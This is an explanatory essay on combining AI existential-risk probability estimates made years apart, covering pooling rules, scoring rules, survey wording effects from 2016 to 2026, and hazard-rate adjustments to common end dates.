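# Combining judgments of AI risk made at different times

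## Probability judgments and the usual ways of averaging them

AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, so we can't estimate the risk from the frequency of past cases. Estimates come from asking people. Since 2016, research groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters, and the answers now span a decade in which AI changed a great deal. Statisticians have long studied how to combine several people's probabilities into one, which they call forecast aggregation. The textbook version of the problem assumes that everyone answers at about the same time, but these answers were given years apart.

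A reader might want to combine three results into one number. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the median probability was 5% for an outcome of advanced AI described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median was 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the estimates of a 2026 expert panel. If AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030, the panel's median probability is 10% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the people alive.

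The average of 5%, 5% and 10% is 6.7%, but these figures come from three different questions, which is a problem in itself. Even if the questions were the same, a reader who averages the figures would already be relying on an earlier choice of averaging rule. The 1,321 answers from 2023 have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the survey's figure more than triples if the mean is used instead of the median.

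### What the number reports

A *subjective probability* is the strength of one person's belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody measures it as an engineer measures a pump's failure rate, and two careful people can hold different ones without either being mistaken. The bets a person would accept can indicate their probability. In the 2021 essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Alex Mennen describes someone who would back a claim at 1:99 and bet against it at 1:9, but would take neither side in between. That person puts the probability somewhere from 1% to 10%. A bet on human extinction never pays out, so betting can't provide this check for the gravest AI risks. Insiders call their figures "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as a best guess. Some of them use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization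 or a loss of control.

Any such guess depends on the forecaster's *information state*, meaning everything he or she both knew and took into account when making it. A researcher who answered in 2016 could not have known about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. One who answered in 2023 had almost certainly heard of it, but may not have thought about it while filling in the form.

A *stale estimate* is one that a forecaster made before relevant information became available. Age is only a rough guide to staleness. Monday's forecast of Saturday's weather is stale by Wednesday, while a probability of one half for a fair coin toss next year will be just as good in eleven months.

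### Three pooling rules

*Pooling* means turning several probability estimates into one by a fixed rule. Write the estimates as p₁, p₂, … pₙ.

The *arithmetic mean*, also called the linear pool, is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n. The *median* is the middle estimate when the estimates are sorted, or the average of the middle two if n is even.

The *geometric mean of odds* first converts each probability p to odds, o = p/(1−p), so 50% becomes 1, 5% becomes 1/19 and 1% becomes 1/99. It then takes the nth root of the product of the n odds and converts the result back to a probability with p = o/(1+o). Averaging the *log-odds*, the natural logarithms of the odds, and converting back gives the same result. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), treats averaging log-odds as perhaps the most natural way to see the rule, which is also called logarithmic pooling.

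Suppose three people say 1%, 5% and 50%. The mean is 56/3, or 18.7%. The median is 5%. The log-odds are −4.60, −2.94 and 0, which average to −2.51. That corresponds to odds of 0.081 and a probability of about 7.5%. Small changes to the inputs show how differently the rules behave:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 50% | 40% | 40% | 39.7% |
| 1%, 5%, 50% | 18.7% | 5% | 7.5% |
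| 0.01%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 1%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 5% | 14.4% |

Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give similar results when the estimates are close together in the middle of the scale, but the results can differ greatly when the estimates span orders of magnitude. The difference between 1% and 0.01% is less than one percentage point, but a factor of about a hundred in odds. The largest estimate dominates the mean probability, which for three estimates can't be less than a third of the largest. One estimate of 50% therefore keeps the mean at or above about 16.7%, however low the other two are. Averaging log-odds sets no such minimum, so one very low estimate can bring the result arbitrarily close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, follow the usual convention that a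 single zero makes the pooled estimate zero unless another estimate is 100%. Anyone averaging log-odds from a large survey therefore has to decide how to treat answers of zero.

AI-risk estimates span orders of magnitude, partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a related study in which college graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The people who gave the low answers had first seen example odds of other unlikely events.

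### Scoring a forecast

Researchers compare the rules by scoring the pooled forecasts against what happened. The *Brier score* for one yes-or-no question is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The *logarithmic score*, written here as a penalty, is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

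The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 1%, another gives it 0.01%, and the event happens. Their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, 2021) links scoring rules to pooling rules by comparing a pooled forecast with that of one forecaster picked at random. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean gives the largest improvement that is guaranteed whichever way the question resolves. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds does. With the estimates of 1%, 5% and 50%, the arithmetic mean beats a random pick by 0.049 Brier points whether or not the event happens, and the geometric mean of odds beats it by 0.174 logarithmic points either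 way. Part of the disagreement over pooling is therefore about whether the gap between 1% and 0.01% matters.

### Rival pictures or shared evidence

The choice of averaging rule depends partly on why the forecasters disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which each rule returns exactly the right probability. The mean is right when the estimates belong to alternative cases, only one of which holds. In the paper's example, the answer to a question about "Cambridge" is yes with probability 30% if the asker means one city and 80% if the asker means the other. If the two readings are equally likely, the probability of yes is 55%.

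A researcher who expects AI systems to stay under close human supervision might put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, while one who expects them to escape it might say 50%. If one of these expectations is roughly correct and the reader cannot tell which, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is the right summary. Mennen defends the mean on these grounds and adds that decisions depend on probabilities. If a catastrophe's probability is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 50%, the expected loss is the same as if it were 18.7%, the arithmetic mean. A planner who used 7.5%, the geometric mean of odds, would underinsure.

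He also points out that probabilities pooled by averaging log-odds may not sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds for A gives 32.5%. By symmetry B and C get the same, so the total is about 97%. In *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, Jaime Sevilla, who favours averaging log-odds, replies that the problem comes from lumping B and C together as "not A" before pooling. Pooling over all three outcomes gives each a third. That is correct, but it means the pooled chance of extinction depends on whether the user of a risk survey treats the alternative as "no extinction" or as a longer list of possible futures.

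The argument for averaging log-odds starts from Bayes' rule. A person who learns something new multiplies the odds of an event by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if it won't. In log-odds this multiplication becomes addition, so a forecaster's final log-odds are a starting point plus a sum of pieces of evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden read the logarithmic pool as an average of the evidence that the experts hold. On this reading, a very low estimate has a large effect on the average because a sensible person would need strong evidence to reach it.

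Logarithmic pooling with weights that sum to one is *externally Bayesian*, meaning that pooling estimates and then updating the result gives the same answer as updating each estimate and then pooling (*Composite Bayesian inference*, 2015). This property matters when the estimates were made at different times. Suppose news arrives that is twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming, so everyone's odds double. The geometric mean of odds for the three estimates rises from 7.5% to 13.9% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 31.5% if we pool first and 26.1% if we update first.

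The mismatch is a weaker objection to the mean than it looks, because it comes from weighting the three estimates equally both before and after the news. If the estimates reflect competing views, the news is also evidence about which view is right. The person who said 50% considered the news more likely than the others did, so that estimate should now carry more weight. Adjusting the weights in proportion to how likely each person considered the news raises the mean from 26.1% to 31.5%.

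The correct combined estimate sometimes lies outside the range of the individual estimates, so no average of them is right. If two experts start from a prior of 50%, gather independent evidence, and each arrive at 25%, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against. Together they have 9 to 1 against, so the correct answer is 10%. With a prior of 10%, the same two reports of 25% would imply 50%. Mennen raises this case against his own rule, and it is the starting point for extremizing, which moves a pooled figure closer to 0% or 100%. Tammet and colleagues show that the geometric mean of odds is exact in the opposite case, where both reports repeat the same evidence.

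We cannot tell from the numbers alone which situation we are in. A commenter on Mennen's essay imagined nine people who give a lottery ticket a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth who gives it 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurdly high, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter kept the same numbers but changed the question to whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. In this case, the mean is much closer to the truth.

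### What the tests found

Results from resolved questions somewhat favour averaging human forecasts in log-odds, but the evidence is mixed. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events, and their log-odds method beat several widely used rules. However, the method also had a parameter for extremizing, so the result doesn't show how well the plain geometric mean of odds would have done. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Sevilla counts two large evaluations in which the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. The geometric mean of odds is usually further from 50% than the mean is, so it will do better wherever a crowd's forecasts are too close to 50%, whether or not the theory behind it is right. In the forecasting tournament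 studied in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), the median generally did better than the mean.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found the opposite with language models. It pooled the answers of 15 models to 94 questions that resolved after their training data ended. The arithmetic mean did best, with a Brier score of 0.313, followed by the median at 0.343 and then the geometric mean of odds. All three did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The models were confidently wrong, and the arithmetic mean probably did best because it stayed closer to 50%. I would not assume the same result holds for a panel with real knowledge of its subject.

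The weight each forecaster gets seems to matter more than the choice between these rules. Peng and colleagues took 1,121 pairs of language models and checked how often a pair could match or beat a stronger third model. With equal weights, 6.2% of pairs did so using the mean and 4.6% using averaged log-odds. Fitting the weights of a linear pool on a separate set of questions raised the share to 28.1%. Sevilla reaches the same conclusion from human forecasts and notes that weighting by recency or track record has worked in some cases.

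All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, but forecasts of human extinction cannot be scored in the same way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If humanity survives, a question about extinction by 2100 stays open until that year, and a question with no deadline never resolves. Scoring forecasters on the years survived so far would not help, because whoever gave the lowest probability would always get the best score. Any case for a pooling rule in this area therefore relies on evidence from elections, wars and markets, where forecasters get regular feedback and very small probabilities are less central.

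A reader of Sevilla's post asked him about almost the same problem: how to combine forecasts of extinction risk that span many orders of magnitude because they fit different probability distributions to the same data. Sevilla's default is the geometric mean of odds, but he preferred the arithmetic mean here because the wide spread meant that the possibility of a very bad tail dominated the uncertainty, and ruling that out was the priority. He would also report the median to show how fragile the guess was. The reader decided to keep using the median.

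## The AI-risk surveys since 2016 and how to make their answers comparable

We can pool the AI-risk estimates only once they refer to the same event over the same period, and at present they don't. The surveys differ in the disasters described and the groups questioned, and only some set an end date. We can adjust for different end dates if we make an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. When the events differ, we can usually conclude only that one estimate should be no larger than another.

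### The surveys and their results

The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the team added four more. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that researchers worried about catastrophe would not be especially likely to reply. Participants got $50. About 15% of the people on the mailing list answered, and 95% of those reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit when they reached the extinction questions.

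The questions have hardly changed, so the series is the best record of how one profession's answers have changed over time, but the 2024 results are missing. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for newer surveys of AI researchers. Grace replied in July of that year that the 2024 results "should be out soon", and her FAQ still lists them as "coming soon".

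For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters, people selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments, and specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They forecast extinction from all causes together as well as from AI, and readers sometimes mistake the all-cause figures for the AI figures. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists medians of 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among the nuclear and biological specialists and 4.75% among the existential-risk generalists. These groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%.

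In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed people who were about to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and half were between 14% and 50%. People who lead organizations devoted to a risk have mostly already concluded that the risk is large, so this group is not a representative sample of experts. The question also did not mention AI, so a respondent who worried about engineered pandemics would have included them in the estimate.

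The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. Some waves repeat an earlier question, as Wave 8 did. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel's 10% in the previous section assumed rapid AI progress by 2030. Without any assumption about progress, the median expert gave 5%.

A dash in the table means that only the medians can be compared. "Human-level AI" means what AI Impacts calls "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

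| Survey and fieldwork | Respondents | Event | End date | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey, 2016 | 352 AI researchers in all | Long-run impact of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such AI exists | None | 5% | – |
| Expert Survey, 12 June–3 August 2022 | 559 of 738 AI researchers | Same as 2016 | None | 5% | 14% |
| Same | 149 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | – |
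| Same | 162 | Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | None | 10% | – |
| Expert Survey, 5–24 October 2023 | 2,704 of 2,778 AI researchers | Same as 2016 | None | 5% | 9% |
| Same | 1,321 | AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Same | 661 | Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | None | 10% | 19.4% |
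| Same | 655 | AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment | Within 100 years (2123) | 5% | 14.4% |
| Persuasion Tournament, June–October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Same | AI experts (some of 59 specialists) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% | – |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders and others working on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
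| Expert AI Panel, Wave 9, 19 May–10 June 2026 | Expert members of the panel | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.3% | – |
| Same | Same | Same | 2050 | 2% | – |
| Same | Same | Same | 2100 | 5% | – |

The repeated medians of 5% make the researchers' views look steadier than they were. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked authors from the same two conferences the question about the long-run impact of human-level AI, and 524 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that their median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while many individual answers change. Between 2022 and 2023 the median stayed the same, but the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from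 14% to 9%.

Some surveys of researchers don't yield a probability. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A person might agree whether they put the probability at 1% or 40%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Someone could hold that policy preference with almost any estimate of the risk, so the result doesn't belong in the table.

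### Which events contain which

One event contains another if it happens whenever the other does. Death from any cause contains death from a car accident, for example, so it has to be at least as probable. Four such relations hold among the events in the table:

- Extinction or permanent disempowerment is at least as probable as extinction.
- The death of over 10% of humanity is at least as probable as extinction by the same date. In the last five years before humanity disappears, everyone alive at the start dies, so extinction always passes the 10% mark.
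- A disaster from any cause is at least as probable as the same disaster from AI.
- A disaster at any time is at least as probable as the same disaster within 100 years, and that in turn is at least as probable as the same disaster by 2100.

If every respondent is consistent, these inequalities also hold for a group's median and mean, but they may not hold between groups. The summit attendees' 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are far apart mainly because the two groups disagree, though their questions also differ.

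Permanent disempowerment and the death of over 10% of humanity could each happen without the other, so neither probability sets a bound on the other. AI systems could take lasting control of governments and economies while most people went on living. An AI-assisted pandemic could kill a fifth of the world's population and leave the survivors in charge. The two probabilities may differ widely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and that the chance of extinction would be around 25%. One summit respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. So respondents to the same question had different events in mind.

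Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the researchers' 5% in her own survey is for extinction, because the question also included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Her team added that phrase to cover any outcome that effectively ends humanity. Some respondents wrote in other bad outcomes, which she takes as a sign that extinction's share may be low.

The researchers' 5% in 2023 and the expert panel's 5% in 2026 are therefore estimates for different events. Suppose one person gave 5% to AI-caused extinction or disempowerment by 2100, and also gave 5% to an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by then. The chance of at least one happening is 5% if they always occur together and 10% if they never do. The chance of extinction, which is included in both, could be anything from zero to 5%.

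To get a single figure for extinction, we would need to know what fraction of mass-death catastrophes end in extinction. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of AI extinction, a ratio of about 0.18. Multiplying the panel's 5% by that ratio gives 0.9% for extinction. But the ratio comes from different people, who answered four years earlier and were unusually sceptical of extinction. An AI expert who thinks that a hostile system would go on to kill the survivors should use a much higher ratio.

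The question about "extremely bad" outcomes needs a different correction, because respondents are asked to assume that human-level AI will exist. Multiplying their answer by the chance that such AI ever arrives gives the unconditional probability of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. For a researcher who gives 80% to its arrival and 5% to an extremely bad impact, the result is 4%. This figure leaves out disasters that weaker AI could cause. The question also sets no lower limit on "extremely bad" and gives extinction only as an example, so a respondent might include a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

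### How much the threshold matters

The expert panel's threshold of 10% of humanity comes to more than 800 million deaths. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a far lower threshold in a June 2026 study. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, for instance to democracy or privacy.

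In late 2025, experts judged 24 AI risks separately in a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the 272 participants came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the risks, which range from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

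Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The two highest figures were 21.5% and 21%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes them as a one-in-five chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm. The expert panel of May 2026 gave a differently defined catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, about one-seventieth of the 21.5% figure.

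Part of that gap comes from asking different people, but changing the threshold can also produce a large gap within a single panel. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts how likely AI is to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and their median was 62%. In the same weeks, the same panel gave 2% for the death of over 10% of humanity by 2050, a factor of 31 lower. An "experts' estimate of AI catastrophe" reported without its threshold could be either number.

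The 24 Delphi figures can't be added up to a total risk either, and the true total could lie anywhere in a very wide range. The chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least 21.5%, the chance of the most likely one. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks are surely not independent, since an AI system that pursued an unintended goal by attacking a power grid would count under at least two headings.

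The two studies are also in some tension. The panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their smaller event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying by 62% gives about 15%. Any catastrophe with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as the panel's smaller event, yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to one category alone over a slightly shorter period. The clause about intangible damage may explain the higher figure, since the panel's question has no such clause. The Delphi participants may also be more worried.

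### What wording did within the 2023 survey

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question, so any difference between the groups' answers comes from the wording or from chance. The survey report includes the exact text of each version.

The basic version of the question asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment. A second group answered the same question with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI advances could cause the disaster, so the second group's probability should be the same or lower. But its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the basic version, and its mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. The medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%, with about 150 people in each group. Psychologists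 call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. Adding detail makes a story easier to imagine, and people then rate it as more probable.

Adding a time limit had less effect. For a disaster "within the next 100 years", the median was still 5%, and the mean was 14.4% instead of 16.2%. Taken literally, these means imply that almost nine-tenths of the danger falls within the next century. Researchers may believe this, or they may have paid little attention to the date.

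The answer format seems to affect the mean most. In the question about the overall impact of human-level AI, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the basic extinction question. If only human-level AI could destroy or disempower humanity, the 9% should have been the higher figure, because it already assumes that such AI exists and also covers other terrible outcomes. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably kept the extreme answers down, whereas a respondent with a single blank to fill can easily write 50% without considering what that leaves for everything else. A less likely explanation is that respondents expected considerable risk from weaker AI.

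AI Impacts treats the results as robust because all four questions produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks hardly any researchers take the risk seriously, since 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance. But a factor of two is large when combining surveys. Someone comparing two surveys with different wording can't treat a move from 5% to 10% as a change of opinion, because small differences in wording produced the same gap within one survey in one month.

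Answers about timing depended even more on how the question was asked. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but that machines could do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Asking for the probability at fixed years, instead of the year at fixed probabilities, also doubled the median wait for the task version from 17 years to 34. Any estimate of the decades in which researchers place the danger has to rely on these answers.

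The study mentioned earlier found a much larger wording effect, a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude among college graduates. The people who saw example odds, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that her respondents answered 5% while believing in a tiny probability. She argues that someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. Her argument is convincing for the median, but we don't know whether the researchers would have answered differently in the 1-in-X format, because nobody gave it to them.

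Two surveys with almost the same wording aren't comparable if their audiences differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the basic 2023 question for people attending an event on the subject. Before the event, their mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The main reason is probably that people who attend such an event are already worried, though the organizers had also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development and had people choose a range instead of filling in a blank, and more than two years had passed.

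### Moving an estimate to another end date

Differences in end dates are easier to deal with. The usual tool is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the rate is constant at λ per year, the probability that the event happens within T years is

P = 1 − e^(−λT).

Suppose that at the end of 2023 a researcher put the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2100, 77 years away, at 5%. Solving for λ gives −ln(0.95)/77, or about 0.067% a year. If no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2026, 74 years remain, and the same hazard gives a 4.8% chance over that period. Raising the chance of *no* catastrophe to the power of the new period divided by the old one, then subtracting the result from 1, gives the same answer without calculating λ, since 1 − 0.95^(74/77) is also about 4.8%.

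The same formula converts the answers from the dated surveys to a common period, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. The researchers' 5% within 100 years becomes 3.7%, because their period ran to 2123. The estimate from the tournament's AI experts falls from 3% to 2.8%, and the one from its superforecasters falls from 0.38% to 0.36%. The answers from the two 2026 surveys barely change. All these adjustments are small compared with the differences in events, wording and respondents.

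A median can be converted after pooling, because the conversion keeps everyone's answers in the same order. A mean has to be recalculated from the individual answers after each one is converted. For example, if one person says 0% and another says 50% for the next 100 years, their mean is 25%. Converting that mean to 75 years gives 19.4%, while converting each answer first gives 0% and 40.5%, with a mean of 20.3%.

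The method fails for questions without an end date. A constant hazard, however small, makes any event practically certain if we wait long enough. Someone who gives a 5% chance to extinction *ever* happening must therefore expect the hazard to fall towards zero at some point, perhaps because humanity solves the problem or spreads beyond its reach. How much of the 5% falls before 2100 depends on when they expect that to happen, which we can't infer from their answer. We can infer only that their figure for 2100 should be no higher than 5%.

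### When the danger is concentrated in a few years

Many people who worry about AI expect the hazard to be highest in the years when AI systems first become more capable than humans, rather than constant over time. If those years go well, the risk afterwards may be much lower.

Write F(t) for the probability that a forecaster originally gave to the event happening by date t. If t passes without the event, the remaining probability by a later date T is

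(F(T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The numerator is the original probability that the event happens in the time remaining. Dividing by 1 − F(t) accounts for the original possibilities that have since been ruled out. The table applies this to a forecast of 5% by 2100 made at the end of 2023, assuming a constant hazard within each period.

| When the forecaster expected the danger | Chance by 2100, seen from the end of 2026 |
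|---|---|
| Evenly over 2024–2100 | 4.8% |
| Only in 2024–2028 | 2.0% |
| Only in the 2040s | 5.0% |

All three forecasters gave the same answer in 2023, but their answers should differ by a factor of up to two and a half by the end of 2026, even if they have learned only that the world still exists. The one who expected the danger in 2024–2028 has seen three of those five years pass safely. The one who expected it in the 2040s has learned nothing about the risk from those three years. We can't distinguish these forecasters using a survey that asked only about 2100.

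When a survey asked about several dates, we can check how forecasters spread the risk over time. The 2026 panel's medians of 0.3%, 2% and 5% by the ends of 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply a roughly constant hazard: about 0.07% a year until the end of 2030, 0.09% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.06% from 2051 to 2100. If we had only the 5% and assumed a constant hazard, we would have estimated 0.3% by 2030 and 1.7% by 2050. A constant hazard also fits the answers about the smaller harm event. If it reached 62% by the end of 2050, a quarter of that probability would fall before late 2030 and half before late 2035. The experts answered 2031 and 2035.

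This regularity is partly an effect of taking medians. Experts who expect the danger in different decades could together produce a smooth curve even if none of them believes in a constant hazard. The regularity is still a reason to use the constant rate for this panel's medians when no better information is available. For a date between two that the panel was asked about, it is better to use only the hazard between those two dates, which gives 3.5% for 2075.

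The assumption of a constant hazard can fail badly, as the 2022 tournament shows. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. A constant hazard would imply about 0.04% by the end of 2030, but they forecast 0.0001%, 400 times lower. For an AI catastrophe, they forecast 0.01% by 2030, where a constant hazard would imply about 0.23%. They expected nearly all the danger to come after 2030, so by their own forecasts, surviving to 2026 was no reason to lower the estimate for 2100.

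The summit attendees, by contrast, probably expect more of the risk to come early. Under a constant hazard, only 9 of their 25 percentage points would fall before the end of 2050. But their median date for a 50% chance of AI that can automate over 90% of jobs is 2033, and people who expect such systems that soon are unlikely to place most of the danger after 2050. Using a constant rate to convert their 25% into a probability by 2050 would therefore probably give too low a figure.

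### "Within ten years" and "by 2100"

The probability in a short-range forecast falls quickly as time passes without a catastrophe. With a constant hazard, a 5% chance of catastrophe "within ten years", given at the end of 2023, falls to 3.5% for the seven years to 2033 if none has occurred by the end of 2026. That is a relative drop of 30%, compared with 4% for a forecast to 2100 over the same three years. The Delphi study's five-year figures fall even faster. After one year without a catastrophe, the highest drops from 21.5% to 17.6%.

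Turning an old ten-year forecast into a new one requires a further assumption. A reader at the end of 2026 who wants the risk over the next ten years needs a figure for 2027 to 2036, and the forecast from 2023 stops in 2033. Extending the same hazard through 2036 brings the answer back to 5%, but the reader has to assume the hazard for those last three years. A ten-year forecast from 2016 has no years left, so we can score it against what happened but can't use it to estimate future risk.

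The two kinds of question also differ when a survey repeats them. "Within the next 100 years" always covers the same length of time, so under a constant hazard the right answer stays the same, but "by 2100" covers a shorter period each year. If a group had answered 5% to the question about 2100 at the end of both 2016 and 2026, the second answer would have implied a yearly hazard about 14% higher, because the same risk would have been spread over 74 years instead of 84. Few respondents who choose between 5% and 10% can have intended so small a difference.

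## When a newer estimate makes an older one redundant

Suppose two estimates refer to the same event and the same end date. If the newer forecaster knew everything behind the older estimate and reasoned correctly, the older estimate adds nothing, and averaging the two makes the result worse, even though it looks cautious. The older estimate still matters if the newer forecaster lacked some of the evidence behind it, and the right combined figure can then be higher than both.

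### Why the older estimate drops out

Two information states are *nested* when one contains everything in the other. For example, a forecaster in 2022 might consider 1,000 equally likely possible histories of the century. Fifty include a catastrophe, so she puts the risk at 5%. By 2026 she has learned whether a promising safety technique works. It works in 700 of the histories, and 14 of those include a catastrophe. It fails in the other 300, and 36 of those include one. So she now puts the risk at 2% if the technique worked and 12% if it failed.

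Suppose it failed. Reminding her that she said 5% in 2022 rules out none of the remaining 300 histories, because she said 5% in all of them, so the probability is still 12%. Averaging her two answers gives 8.5%, which is too low given what she knows.

The general proof uses the *law of iterated expectations*, by which a probability formed with less information equals the average of the probabilities one might hold with more, weighted by how likely each is. In the example, 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%. The next step is to find the probability a reader should give the catastrophe after seeing only the older estimate, p, and the newer one, q.

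1. The forecaster's 2026 knowledge fixes both numbers. She calculates q from it, and she still knows everything from which she calculated p.
2. The reader therefore knows less than she does. By the law, the reader's probability is the average of the probabilities she might hold in 2026, taken over all the situations in which her two answers are p and q.
3. She holds q in every one of those situations, so the average is q.

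The older number p no longer appears. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) use the same step for a single forecast to show that if people report the correct probability given the information they used, the events they give a 12% chance happen 12% of the time.

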